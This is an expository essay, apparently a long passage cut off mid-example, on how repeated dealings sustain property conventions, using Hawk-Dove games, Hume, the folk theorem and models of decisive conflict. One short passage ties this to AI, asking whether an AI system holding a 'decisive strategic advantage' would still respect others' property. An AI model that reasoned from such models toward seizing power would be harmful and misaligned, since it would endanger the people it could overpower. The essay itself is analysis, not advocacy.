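# Property conventions sustained by repeated contests, and what happens when one contest is decisive

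## Property conventions and why repetition matters to them

A property convention is a pattern of behaviour in which people, animals or states leave one another in possession of what they hold, each preferring to go along with it as long as the others do. Courts and police enforce most human property, but they can't fully explain these conventions, because animals have them too. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006) report in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* that animals from sea urchins to mammals show a prior-residence effect, in which whoever arrived first tends to win the dispute or face none. The economist Robert Sugden (2005), in *Property*, asks whether rules of ownership could likewise evolve and enforce themselves among people who have no law and care only about their own interests. One common answer is that the parties expect to meet again,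 so whoever takes something today will suffer for it in later dealings.

Suppose two farmers live on either side of a stream, each with a barn, and no sheriff is within reach. Every autumn either could cross over and empty the other's barn, but neither does. One possible reason is that each farmer guards his barn with a pitchfork, which makes a raid too risky regardless of what happens next year. Another is that the barns are unguarded, but each farmer expects the other to retaliate next autumn if he raids. Now suppose one farmer hires enough men to drive the other off the land for good. He no longer has to fear retaliation next autumn, but the pitchfork may still deter him, depending on how much harm his neighbour can do while being driven off.

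### Hawk, Dove and Bourgeois

The standard philosophical account of convention comes from David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes it as arguably still the received view. Lewis was thinking of coordination problems, in which people gain by coordinating their actions, as drivers do when they keep to the same side of the road. Smit quotes Lewis's analysis clause by clause and raises four objections to it. One clause requires that everyone have approximately the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions. Property fits that clause badly, since two people who want the same barn disagree about who should have it. Property better fits the clause that everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that all but one already do. An account of property needs only the core of this clause, which is that each party would rather follow the pattern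 while the others do.

Biologists used the Hawk-Dove game to explain how such a pattern can survive a conflict of interest. Two animals compete for a prize worth V. A Hawk attacks and fights until its opponent retreats or one of them is injured, which lowers the injured animal's payoff by C. A Dove displays but retreats if attacked. Two Hawks are equally likely to win, so each averages (V − C)/2. A Hawk that meets a Dove gets V and the Dove gets nothing, while two Doves average V/2 each. If, for illustration, V = 4 and C = 10, two Hawks average −3 each, which is worse than the 0 an animal gets by retreating.

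If nothing distinguishes the contestants, neither type takes over. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, show that the stable strategy, meaning one that no rare mutant can beat with a different strategy, is then to attack with probability V/C. Here that probability is 0.4, so about one meeting in six ends in a fight, and the average payoff is 1.2.

Things improve a good deal once the animals can condition on an uncorrelated asymmetry, a difference between contestants, such as who arrived first, that settles a dispute without showing who would win a fight. Biologists call one such strategy Bourgeois: fight when you are the owner and give way when you are the intruder. If each animal is the owner half the time, the average payoffs to the strategy in the left-hand column are these:

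| | against Hawk | against Dove | against Bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Bourgeois** | −1.5 | 3 | 2 |

The last column shows why the convention holds. In a population of Bourgeois players, another Bourgeois wins the prize as owner and retreats as intruder, so it averages 2. A Hawk wins the prize as owner but has to fight the owner when it intrudes, so it averages (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5. A Dove shares the prize as owner and gets nothing as intruder, so it averages 1. In *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, Grafen (1987) states the general condition that the prize must be worth less than the injury (V < C).

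The opposite rule, under which owners always leave and intruders always take over, is stable under the same condition as the rule that favours owners. So is a rule that whoever faces the sun gives way, an example from Kokko and colleagues. Human law often uses the rule that favours the first arrival. *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games* lists adverse possession, fisheries, seabed minerals, the radio spectrum and satellite orbits among the areas where courts have recognised "first come, first served" or "finders keepers".

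Maynard Smith and Parker doubted that any actual asymmetry between animals in a dispute is perfectly uncorrelated with strength or with the value of the prize, but they had two experiments that came close. Male swallowtail butterflies in California hold hilltops where females come to mate, and a strange male normally retreats when the occupant challenges him. Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days for two weeks, keeping each in the dark in between, and then released both on the same day. Both had been owners of the hilltop, and they fought a long and damaging contest. This result comes from a single pair of butterflies and is known from a personal communication. Hans Kummer's experiment with hamadryas baboons was better designed. He left a male with an unfamiliar female for fifteen minutes while a second male watched, then let the second male in, and the newcomer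 left the pair alone. Kummer later repeated the test with another female and the two males' roles reversed. The first arrival again kept the female, so a difference in strength between the males can't explain both results.

Kokko and colleagues report that by 2006 most biologists had come to doubt that pure convention explains territories in the wild, because a close look usually turns up some difference between owners and intruders in fighting ability or in what the territory is worth to them. But in their own model, where death rates and vacancies depend on how often the animals fight, full or partial respect for ownership can evolve even among equally strong animals.

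### Resistance now and punishment later

None of this requires the same two animals to meet again. Maynard Smith and Parker explicitly leave previous experience with the same opponent out of their analysis, so they do not count the familiar stand-offs between neighbouring birds as evidence for it. An intruder that meets a Bourgeois owner gets −3 if it attacks and 0 if it leaves, and both payoffs depend only on that encounter.

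Repetition still matters here because it allows contestants to learn, or natural selection to establish, that owners fight and intruders leave. Sugden, in a passage that Crawford (2022) quotes, writes of "self-reinforcing expectations" that grow out of repeated interaction, so that "a society can be ordered without anyone ordering it". Once these expectations are in place, an intruder would do better to leave even if it knew this was its last contest.

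This support is limited by the owner's power to do harm. If a stronger intruder wins fights with probability x, attacking an owner who will fight back is worth Vx − C(1 − x) on average, where V is the value of the property and C is the cost of losing a fight. The intruder stays away only if this is negative, which means C/V must be greater than x/(1 − x). Maynard Smith and Parker derive this inequality as the condition for what they call a paradoxical convention, in which the stronger side gives way. With V = 4 and C = 10, the intruder breaks even at x = 5/7, or about 0.71. An intruder who wins 60 per cent of fights loses 1.6 on average by attacking. One who wins 90 per cent gains 2.6, so the weaker owner's willingness to fight does not deter the attack. Maynard Smith and Parker thought such conventions unlikely in nature, because a population is more likely to settle on the rule that the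 stronger side wins.

This account also has a gap, because the game has both animals choose at once. If the intruder has already attacked and plainly means to continue, an owner of equal strength gets −3 by fighting and 0 by leaving. A calculating owner would therefore leave, and a calculating intruder would know this. The owner's threat works only if something commits it to fight, whether an inherited habit, anger, or a wish to deter the next intruder. If the motive is deterrence, the expectation of later contests helps sustain even the defence at the barn door.

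Restraint towards someone who could be robbed safely today needs a different explanation. When the barn is unguarded and the neighbour is asleep, taking is worth 4 and refraining is worth 0, and the owner's readiness to defend the barn is irrelevant because there will be no fight. The prospect of later punishment can still deter the taker, whether the neighbour raids back, refuses to trade, or persuades others to do the same. According to the folk theorem, a well-known result in game theory, sufficiently patient players can sustain restraint in this way. Here repetition itself gives the taker a reason to refrain, so a taker who expects no later rounds no longer has that reason.

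Most real property rests on some mixture of the fear of immediate force and the fear of later reprisals, and it's often hard to tell from outside which matters more. A quiet border between two states looks the same whether each side fears the other's army today or its reprisals next year. The difference shows when one state stops expecting future contests, because then only the other's present strength deters it.

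### Hume on property and on unequal strength

Both ideas were already present in the eighteenth century. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume observes that external possessions are the only goods that others can both seize and enjoy. Nobody can take away the satisfactions of another's mind, and a thief gains nothing by depriving someone of the advantages of his body, but grain and cattle keep their value when they change hands, and there is never enough to go round. The remedy is a convention to leave everyone in possession of what he has acquired. Hume insists that it involves no promise. Each person sees that it is in his interest to leave others their goods provided they do the same for him, just as two men rowing a boat pull together by convention without promising each other anything. The rule "arises gradually" and gains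 force through "our repeated experience of the inconveniences of transgressing it". That experience leads people to expect regular conduct from one another, and "'tis only on the expectation of this, that our moderation and abstinence are founded".

The account looks weakest in its comparison with rowing. A man who stops rowing spoils the trip for himself too, but a man who empties his neighbour's barn while his own is left alone has two barns' worth of grain. Course notes for Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2018* (2018) set out the choices in a two-by-two table and argue that Hume treats the lopsided outcomes, in which one side takes and the other refrains, as never really available, because the victim would start taking too. If they are available, even briefly, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by taking, whatever the other does, but both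 end up worse off than if both had refrained.

Hume saw at least part of the difficulty. He grants that a single act of justice may run against a person's interest, and that a man may impoverish himself by his integrity and have reason to wish the rules suspended just this once. He replies that the whole scheme is worth far more to everyone than any exception, because without it society would dissolve. That explains why a person should want the scheme to survive, but not why he should keep to it when his own breach would leave it standing, and Hume concedes that people in a large society easily lose sight of the connection between one breach and general disorder. He also appeals to sympathy with those who suffer, education, and above all reputation, which he says nothing affects more than how we treat other people's property. But reputation is a form of later punishment, so it can restrain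 a person only if he expects future dealings in which it will matter.

In *Of Justice*, part of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume imagines a rational species living among us, so much weaker in body and mind that its members could not resist us or ever "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would not owe them justice, and they could have no property against us: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment*, points out that these creatures can obey, give up possessions and resent their position, yet are neither parties to the conventions of justice nor beneficiaries of them.

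This is an early statement of the problem, though Hume's examples complicate it. He says that human beings stand in this position towards animals, and that Europeans' great superiority over the peoples they called Indians tempted them to imagine themselves in the same position and throw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". The weaker party therefore lost both its property and the gentle treatment it was supposed to rely on. Hume puts women in a different position. He thinks men acting together have the force to keep women without property in every country, but women are commonly able to break up the men's alliance, and a group's combined strength protects its members only while they stay together.

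### Decisive contests

Hume's creatures are harmless from the start, so they can neither resist now nor punish later. The farmer across the stream can fight tonight and, unless he loses everything, could retaliate next autumn. A decisive contest is one whose loser can never again resist, retaliate or compete. Afterwards the winner has nothing more to fear from the loser, but he first has to get through the fight, and other neighbours may be watching.

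The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. Writers on AI ask whether an AI system with such a lead, or a group of people using such a system, would still have any reason to respect others' property.

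## How repeated dealings make respect for property pay

Suppose both barns by the stream stand unguarded, so that fear of a fight plays no part, and every autumn each farmer decides whether to raid the other's grain or leave it alone. If both leave it alone, each gets 3. If one raids while the other stays at home, the raider gets 5 and his neighbour gets 0. If both raid, they trample much of the grain and get 1 each. The numbers are only an illustration. A farmer's payoffs are then:

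| | neighbour respects | neighbour raids |
|---|---|---|
| **Farmer respects** | 3 | 0 |
| **Farmer raids** | 5 | 1 |

If the farmers face each other for only one autumn, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, which Hume's comparison with rowing leaves out. Two calculating farmers will raid each other and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if neither had raided.

Now suppose the farmers face the same choice every autumn. Each weights next autumn's payoff by a discount factor, δ, relative to this autumn's. This factor can reflect impatience, the chance that there will be a next round, or both. A farmer who values next year's grain at 90 per cent of this year's, and sees an 80 per cent chance that both farmers will still be farming there, has a δ of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

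### Permanent retaliation

Suppose each farmer respects the other's barn until somebody raids, and from then on both raid every autumn for ever. Game theorists call this a trigger strategy. A farmer who goes on respecting gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which comes to 3/(1 − δ). One who raids gets 5 this autumn and 1 in every later one, which comes to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Respect pays at least as well if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

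Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.4, respect is worth 5 and raiding about 5.67, so the farmer raids. At δ = 0.8, respect is worth 15 and raiding 9. If δ is purely the chance of another round, the dealings last about 1.7 autumns on average at δ = 0.4 and 5 at δ = 0.8.

The threat is believable because a farmer who expects his neighbour to raid every year does better by carrying it out. He gets 1 by raiding back and 0 by staying at home. No harsher threat would work better, since a farmer can always secure 1 a year by raiding, so the farmers can't sustain respect in every season when δ is below 0.5. They could still avoid a permanent feud by taking turns at robbing each other. The one who is robbed this autumn accepts it for the sake of next autumn's haul, and with these payoffs that arrangement holds from δ = 0.25.

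An endless feud over one barn is a severe punishment. The political scientist Axelrod (2000) gives tit for tat as an example of a gentler strategy. A player cooperates on the first move, then copies whatever the other player did last. Axelrod argues that the shadow of the future, meaning the influence of expected later rounds on present choices, gives even egoists a basis for cooperation. He had earlier invited game theorists to submit strategies for a computer tournament with the four payoffs used here. Tit for tat won against 13 other entries, and won again when he repeated the tournament with a field of 62.

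Gentler punishment deters raiding only at a higher δ, though. Against a neighbour who plays tit for tat, a farmer can raid every other autumn and collect 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − δ²). Steady respect pays at least as much only if δ is at least 2/3. The victim of a raid may also do better by not retaliating. Suppose δ is 0.8, both farmers play tit for tat, and one of them has just raided. If the victim raids back, the two will alternate from then on, and his payoffs will total about 13.9. If he lets the matter drop, they return to mutual respect and he gets 15, so the raider can expect a calculating victim not to retaliate.

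Biologists have argued over a similar weakness. In *Types of evolutionary stability and the problem of cooperation*, Bendor and Swistak (1995) say that Axelrod and William Hamilton's conclusion that tit for tat is evolutionarily stable is widely recognised, but note that others have made different claims. One difficulty is that if every farmer in the valley plays tit for tat, a farmer who would never retaliate does just as well as his neighbours, because nobody raids him. Such farmers can become common without anyone noticing, and raiding then becomes worthwhile.

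### The folk theorem

The folk theorem turns on a player's minmax payoff, which is what he can secure for himself when everyone else is trying to hold him down. For farmer 1 it is

m₁ = min over a₂ of max over a₁ of g₁(a₁, a₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are the two farmers' actions and g₁ is farmer 1's payoff in one autumn. The neighbour picks the action that hurts most, and farmer 1 makes the best of it. Here the worst the neighbour can do is raid, and the best reply is to raid back, so m₁ = 1. No equilibrium can give a farmer a lower average than this, because he would do better to ignore the arrangement and raid every year.

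Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, prove that two players can sustain any average payoffs (v₁, v₂) in an infinitely repeated game if some mixture of actions achieves those payoffs, v₁ > m₁ and v₂ > m₂, and δ is below 1 but close enough to it. The payoffs are sustained by a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which nobody gains by departing from the plan at any point, even after someone has already broken it. Mutual respect meets the payoff conditions because its payoff of 3 is more than 1.

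The hard part of the proof is making the punishers willing to punish. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which the punisher loses 2 a round while holding the offender to 0. He will do this only if he would be punished more severely for refusing, and someone else must then be willing to inflict that punishment, and so on. If players discount the future, these threats eventually fail, because a very long punishment isn't much worse than a fairly long one. In their solution for two players, both punish each other for a fixed number of rounds after any breach, restart the count if either deviates, and then return to the original arrangement. With the farmers' payoffs and δ = 0.8, two autumns of mutual raiding are enough to deter a raid. The raider gains 2 today but loses 2 in each of the next two seasons, a loss he values today at 1.6 + 1.28 = 2.88.

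With three or more players, mutual punishment of this kind may be impossible. Fudenberg and Maskin instead have the others punish the offender for a while and then receive a small permanent bonus for doing so. This works only if payoffs can vary separately from player to player. If everyone always receives the same amount, nobody can reward the punishers without also rewarding the offender, and the theorem can fail.

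### When one neighbour is stronger

The prisoner's dilemma has so far treated the two farmers as equals, but most neighbours are not. In *A Model of the Origins of Basic Property Rights* (Muthoo 2002), each of two players decides how much to work, sees what the other has produced, and then chooses whether to fight for it. If player i fights, they win all of player j's output with probability pᵢ. Without secure property, both work less than they otherwise would because the other may take part of their harvest.

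Muthoo uses the same kind of trigger strategy, with a return to insecure property as the punishment, and finds that player i respects the other's output only if

δᵢ ≥ 1 − Δᵢ/(pᵢ × E).

Here Δᵢ is what player i gains each period from having secure property on both sides, and E is the extra output a neighbour produces when he feels safe. A strong but unproductive player may have a negative Δᵢ, because he lives better by stealing than by keeping what he grows. The threshold is then above 1, so this threat will not make him respect his neighbour's property, however patient he is. The farmers' table gives the same result if the stronger farmer's payoff from mutual raiding rises from 1 to 4, since he would need a δ of (5 − 3)/(5 − 4) = 2.

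The weaker player can still hand over part of his output each period. Muthoo shows that such payments can secure property in some cases where the threat of a return to ordinary insecurity fails on its own, because the two players together always produce more when neither fears theft. The weaker player can also make a harsher threat, to stop working altogether and fight every time. Muthoo notes that players who hardly discount the future can sustain secure property whatever their skills, though he doesn't think such patience very plausible.

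In Muthoo's model, a player who gets better at fighting at first becomes less willing to respect property. Past a certain point he becomes more willing, because his neighbour hardly works when property is insecure, so there is little to steal. This gives a very strong player a selfish reason for restraint, but only if he depends on someone else's future work. A thief in the model can take a harvest but not the victim's capacity to produce or fight, which Muthoo lists as a limitation.

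### Which rule, if any

Fudenberg and Maskin's result shows that patient people can sustain respect for property, but not that they will. Mutual raiding remains an equilibrium at every δ. A farmer who expects a raid each autumn can't do better than raid back, because if he alone turns peaceful, he still gets robbed. As Rasmusen (1992) puts the theorem, an infinitely repeated game has many different equilibrium outcomes.

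Some of the outcomes that repeated dealings can sustain look more like tribute than property. Suppose that every second autumn farmer A empties farmer B's barn while B leaves A's alone, and in the other years neither raids. A averages about 4 and B about 1.5. B still does better than the 1 he would get from a feud, and if both farmers have a δ of 0.85, neither gains by breaking the pattern. The working paper *Predatory equilibria* has a related result from a model in which people can either produce or take what others produce. Repetition allows more cooperative outcomes there, but these may involve larger transfers of income from one player to the other.

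The farmers also need to agree on what counts as taking. The table describes farmers who already know whose grain is whose, but ownership is less obvious for goods that nobody has grown. In *Spontaneous Order*, Sugden (1989) describes an unwritten rule about driftwood in a Yorkshire fishing village. Whoever reached a stretch of shore first after high tide could take what he liked and pile it above the tide line. Two stones on top marked the pile as his, and his claim lapsed if he left it there for two more high tides. A different number of stones or tides would presumably have worked as well. Once villagers have seen people leave marked piles alone a few times, they expect the next one to be safe and expect trouble if they touch it.

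Precedent works here by drawing everyone's attention to the same equilibrium, an idea that the economist Roger Myerson, in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, takes from Thomas Schelling. In one of his examples, a taxi driver and a passenger are alone in a street with a $20 note on the ground between them. If one claims the note and the other walks away, the claimant gets it. If both claim it, they quarrel, which hurts both. In one equilibrium the driver claims the note and the passenger leaves, and in another they do the reverse. The payoffs would be the same if the passenger were replaced by a pedestrian who never took a ride, but most people would expect the driver to end up with the note only when the other person is the passenger. The two cases differ only in what happened earlier, which affects the outcome because both people expect it to.

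Without such a shared expectation, both may claim the note and keep arguing. In the symmetric equilibrium of Myerson's game, where arguing costs $1 a minute, each player has about a 5 per cent chance of giving up each minute. The quarrel lasts nearly ten minutes on average, and its expected cost equals the expected gain. A rule that favours one side at random would leave the pair better off.

Myerson also shows where this explanation stops applying. In another of his examples, each member of a group writes down one person's name, and all get paid if the names match, with a larger sum for the person named. A stranger who puts a crown on one player's head can determine which name they write, because everyone expects everyone else to write that player's name. If the players instead earn $100 whenever anybody writes their own name, each writes his own and the crown makes no difference. Likewise,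 custom can help farmers settle on respect for property when respect is one of several equilibria. If one farmer's payoffs change so that raiding is best for him whatever happens afterwards, an old custom gives him no selfish reason to refrain.

### What the argument takes for granted

The threshold of 0.5 depends on the same game being repeated each year. Suppose that δ is 0.8 and that one autumn the neighbour's barn holds a treasure that would bring a raider 20 instead of 5. Under permanent retaliation, the raider would lose 2 in each later season, equivalent to losing 8 today, but the raid gains him 17 now. He therefore raids, even though respect would have been sustainable with ordinary harvests. Any single haul worth more than 11 would also make raiding worthwhile.

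The victim must also know that he has been robbed. If he notices a raid with probability q, the raider's expected loss shrinks in proportion, and respect pays only if q is at least (1 − δ)/δ. He must therefore notice at least one raid in four when δ = 0.8, and two in three when δ = 0.6. With several neighbours, he also needs some idea of which one robbed him. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extends the theorem to games in which players see only noisy public signs of what others did. Its central condition is that, under some pattern of play, a breach by one player and a breach by another would never produce the same probabilities of public outcomes. Footprints leading towards one farm help to meet this condition more than an empty barn, which looks the same whoever robbed it.

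The victim must also still be there and able to punish. This assumption is built into the farmers' sum, where a raider receives only 1 in each later autumn because his neighbour keeps raiding him. If the neighbour can no longer raid, taking the grain does not reduce the raider's later income.

### A known last round

Players must also not know which round will be the last. Suppose that a company will flood the valley after the tenth harvest and both farmers know it. In the tenth autumn they have no future dealings to protect, so both raid. Nothing they do in the ninth can change that, so they have no reason to hold back then either. The same reasoning applies to the eighth, and so on back to the first, so both raid from the start. Game theorists call this backward induction. Each step back requires the players to assume more about each other. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) point out in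 *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* that taking in the last round is best whatever a player believes about his opponent. But in the ninth round a farmer must expect his neighbour to raid in the tenth regardless, and in the first he must expect the whole chain of reasoning to hold.

Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledge that people often do cooperate in long games with a known end, and offer an explanation. Suppose each farmer sees a 10 per cent chance that the other is a stubborn type who respects until somebody raids and then raids for ever, even when he loses by it. If n harvests remain, raiding now brings at most 5 + (n − 1). Respecting until somebody raids brings 3n against a stubborn neighbour and at worst n − 1 against any other, so on average it brings at least 0.3n + 0.9(n − 1), ignoring discounting. Respecting therefore brings more than raiding when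 25 or more harvests remain. So a small chance that the neighbour is stubborn can preserve respect through most of a long game, though it doesn't guarantee respect near the end.

The unravelling also depends on the prisoner's dilemma having only one equilibrium in a single round. Fudenberg and Maskin cite work showing that games with several equilibria can support results like the folk theorem even over a limited number of rounds, because players can reward or punish one another by choosing which equilibrium to play at the end. Contests over property in which the owner will fight, such as the Hawk-Dove game, often have several equilibria, so a farmer who will fight for his crop may be safe even in the tenth autumn.

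Repeated dealings give a farmer less reason to respect his neighbour's property if he can drive the neighbour off the land for good. Both farmers may expect many more harvests if neither attacks, but if the stronger one attacks and wins, the dealings end and he escapes the punishment that was supposed to deter him. This differs from the case in which both farmers know that the valley will flood after the tenth harvest and can reason backwards from that date. Keeping the end date uncertain doesn't help here, because the attacker chooses it. The neighbour's reputation for stubborn revenge doesn't help either if losing leaves him no means of revenge. A flood removes both farmers' reason for restraint in the same year, whereas the power to win for good removes it only for the farmer who has that power, and only to the extent that he is sure of winning.

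## What changes when one contest can end the dealings for good

Suppose that the valley's whole harvest is worth 1 a year and that one farmer gets a share s of it as long as peace lasts. He can attack his neighbour once, at a one-off cost of c, and he wins with probability p. If he wins, his neighbour is gone and he gets 1 − d every year from then on, where d is the part of the harvest that disappears because of the fight. If he loses, he never gets anything again. Peace is worth s/(1 − δ) to him and an attack is worth p(1 − d)/(1 − δ) − c, so the attack pays when

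p(1 − d) − s > c(1 − δ).

Take a strong farmer who gets half the harvest in peace (s = 0.5) and would win nine fights in ten (p = 0.9). Fighting would cost him a tenth of every later harvest (d = 0.1), plus one full year's harvest at the start (c = 1). These numbers, like the others about farmers below, are only an illustration. What he can expect depends on δ:

| δ | value of peace | value of attacking |
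|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 0.69 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| 0.8 | 2.50 | 3.05 |
| 0.9 | 5.00 | 7.10 |

He attacks only if δ is above 0.69. Under permanent retaliation, the impatient farmer raided. Here the attacker takes a loss once and gains every year, so the more he cares about the future, the more reason he has to attack.

Patience doesn't make every attack worthwhile. If d is 0.5, attacking brings him an average of 0.45 a year, less than the 0.5 he gets in peace. If d is 0.1, he must win at least 56 per cent of the time for an attack to be worthwhile, however patient he is. Burnt barns raise d, and so does losing a neighbour whose skill and labour produced much of the harvest.

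For an attack to be worthwhile, the gain also has to last. Suppose that each year, whoever won, there is a chance r that the farmers return to their old shares. The condition for attacking is then the same with δ(1 − r) in place of δ, so the strong farmer needs δ(1 − r) to be above 0.69. If the loser has a one-in-three chance of coming back each year, attacking isn't worthwhile at any δ, even without counting any revenge he might take on his return.

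### The owner who fights back

The owner's readiness to fight protects him in the Hawk-Dove game even without later rounds, but it also deters less when one fight settles everything. An intruder gains by attacking if his chance of winning, p, is greater than C/(V + C), where V is the prize and C is the cost of losing. With the earlier values of V = 4 and C = 10, this threshold is 71 per cent. If the territory instead yields 4 every season and the winner keeps it for good, then with δ at 0.9 the prize is worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40, and the threshold falls to 20 per cent.

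Animals of equal strength would respect ownership in the first case but not in the second, where an intruder with an even chance of winning gains 15 on average by attacking. When winning also secures every future prize, the gain may well outweigh the harm from injury.

However, C may rise too, because the loser of a decisive contest loses his own future. Suppose the attacker already has a farm worth 30, which he keeps if he wins but loses along with everything else if he is beaten. His C is then 40 instead of 10, and he needs a 50 per cent chance of winning to break even. A landless attacker still needs only 20 per cent. The owner's readiness to fight therefore deters people with good prospects much better than people with none.

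### Why even equal rivals may fight

The attack inequality suggests that two equal rivals who share the harvest equally should never fight. If p and s are both 0.5, the left-hand side can't be above zero, whatever δ is. *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) shows that they may still fight, because armed rivals at peace must keep putting resources into arms, which the inequality leaves out.

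In their model, each side divides its resources between guns and butter. Guns raise a side's chance of winning a war and improve its bargaining position if there is no war. The two sides can agree on how to share the butter, but they can't make an enforceable agreement to stop buying guns. War destroys all but a fraction φ of the output.

If there is only one period, the two sides always settle, because a settlement can give each side what it would expect from war plus part of what war would have destroyed. Both still buy guns, because guns influence the terms. Suppose all the butter is in dispute, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the guns, and they split the savings from peace equally. Each side then puts a fraction φ/(1 + φ) of its resources into guns, where φ is the share of output that would survive a war. Guns affect the terms less when war would be more destructive,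 so this fraction falls from one-half if war would destroy nothing to three-eighths if it would destroy 40 per cent of output.

With two periods, war in the first eliminates the loser, so the winner needs no guns in the second. Rivals who settle in the first period have to arm again in the second. War is then better for both sides, in expectation, if the surviving fraction of output is above

φ̂(γ) = [√(4 + 8γ + 5γ²) − γ] / [2(1 + γ)],

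where γ measures how much the second period matters relative to the first. Adding up both sides' butter gives the same formula, if war damage carries over into the second period. Call the butter available in the first period 1. If the rivals settle, they have 1 now and γ/(1 + φ) later, after paying for guns. If they fight, there is φ now and γφ later. As they are evenly matched, each expects half of either total, so both prefer war when φ(1 + γ) is greater than 1 + γ/(1 + φ). With γ = 1 and φ = 0.85, for example, war leaves 1.70 in all and settlement about 1.54.

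For equal rivals in this model, the threshold φ̂ is 0.78 when the two periods matter equally, so they gain from war if it destroys less than 22 per cent of output. When the second period matters four times as much as the first, the threshold falls to 0.68, and they gain if war destroys less than 32 per cent. As γ grows without limit, φ̂ approaches 0.62, so they never gain from a war that destroys more than about 38 per cent, however much they care about the future.

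The two sides could apparently do better still by tossing a coin and having the loser disarm, which would spare them the destruction of war and the need for guns later. In *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal theory, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) give the political scientist Robert Powell's answer that nobody can commit to respecting the toss. Unlike the loser of a decisive war, the loser of a toss still has his guns and could refuse to disarm.

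The survey also mentions the possibility that, if the rivals face each other indefinitely, the threat of a renewed arms race may keep both sides' arsenals small, which removes the reason for war. Patience would then help peace in the usual way. But in a model by Debs and Monteiro that the survey describes, a very patient side has the most to gain from breaking an understanding to keep arsenals small. A new weapon would shift the balance in that side's favour permanently, and it costs the same however patient the side is.

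An earlier model pointed in this direction. In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) found that rivals waste more when they value the future more, when their resources can grow faster, when they start with more, and when conflict is more effective. Their model doesn't let the rivals settle, so the result is about how much rivalry wastes, not when a settlement would break down. Garfinkel and Skaperdas added the choice between settling and fighting, and McBride and Skaperdas later tested that choice in the laboratory.

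Skaperdas (2007), in *An economic approach to analyzing civil wars*, applies the idea to governments and rebels, who often keep fighting even though they could save lives and money by compromising. He cites a median length of seven years for civil wars. Long wars fit the theory, but they also fit the other explanation he discusses, that the two sides disagree about their chances, so we can't tell from a war's length which explanation is right.

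Garfinkel and Skaperdas's rivals also differ greatly from a dominant party and its victim. Equal rivals fight to escape an arms race in which both spend heavily. A dominant party may need to spend little to keep a weak neighbour in check, so eliminating him saves it little on guns. But it is much less likely to lose, and by winning it would gain everything the neighbour still holds. Whether it attacks depends mostly on how much of the harvest it already gets in peace.

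### Why the folk theorem does not cover this case

Economists have extended the folk theorem from repeated games to stochastic games. In a stochastic game, payoffs also depend on a state, such as who holds which land or machines, and players' actions influence how that state changes. Dutta (1995) proved one such extension in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, although he noted that players have many more ways to deviate in these games than in repeated ones.

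Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, explain that Dutta's theorem covers irreducible games, in which no single player can keep the game from reaching any of its states. There must be a route from every state to every other, and at each step the other players must be able to give the next state some chance of occurring, whatever this one player does. One of their examples is a model of competing firms in which a firm is likely to gain know-how when it makes a sale and to lose some through forgetting, so even a firm that is far ahead can lose its lead.

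In an irreducible game, the state today has little effect on the distant future. A very patient player can therefore secure almost the same payoff wherever the game now stands, so the others can always threaten him with something worse than cooperation. That threat can fail for the farmers if one of them can leave for good. While both are in the valley, they can hold each other to a minmax payoff of 1 a year by raiding each other's barns. Once one has left, nobody can limit the winner's payoff, and the valley stays in that state permanently. Game theorists call this an absorbing state.

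Fudenberg and Yamamoto show how much an absorbing state can matter by observing that any game played only once can count as the first period of a two-state stochastic game, if play then moves to the second state and stays there. The players may live forever and discount their future payoffs, but they have no more reason to cooperate than if they had met only once. Irreversible changes can also make backward induction possible.

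Irreducibility is one of a set of conditions under which patience is enough to make cooperation possible. The theorem doesn't cover games that lack it, so they have to be worked out one at a time. For example, the strong farmer attacks if d is 0.1 but not if it is 0.5, although his victory would be irreversible in both cases.

A reversible change can also matter if it is slow to reverse. Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, study players who meet more and more often while the state's rate of change and the players' discount rate stay fixed. Neighbours who deal with each other every day but might fight one war in a generation are closer to this setting than to Dutta's. They can punish small offences quickly, but whoever wins the war may benefit from the result for most of the future he cares about.

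### Why the strong party may not settle for tribute

The strong farmer could still do better than attack. With δ at 0.9, attacking is worth 7.1 to him, the same as receiving 0.71 of the harvest each year in peace. His neighbour would win only one fight in ten, so fighting is worth at most 0.09 a year to the neighbour. Any bargain that gives the strong farmer between 0.71 and 0.91 of the harvest therefore leaves both better off than fighting.

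Such a bargain can last even if nobody enforces it. Baliga and Sjöström show that dividing the prize in proportion to strength gives each side more than it expects from war, if both sides know the balance of power and neither gains by striking first. Neither side then wants to attack, as long as their relative strength stays the same. An attack is more likely when one side expects its advantage to shrink.

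The political scientist James Fearon and Powell did much of the research on this commitment problem. Suppose one farmer is getting weaker and the other stronger. The harvest is worth 1 a year, δ is 0.9, and a war would cost each farmer 1, with the winner taking every harvest afterwards. The farmer who is getting stronger would have a 30 per cent chance of winning a war this year, but a 60 per cent chance from next year on.

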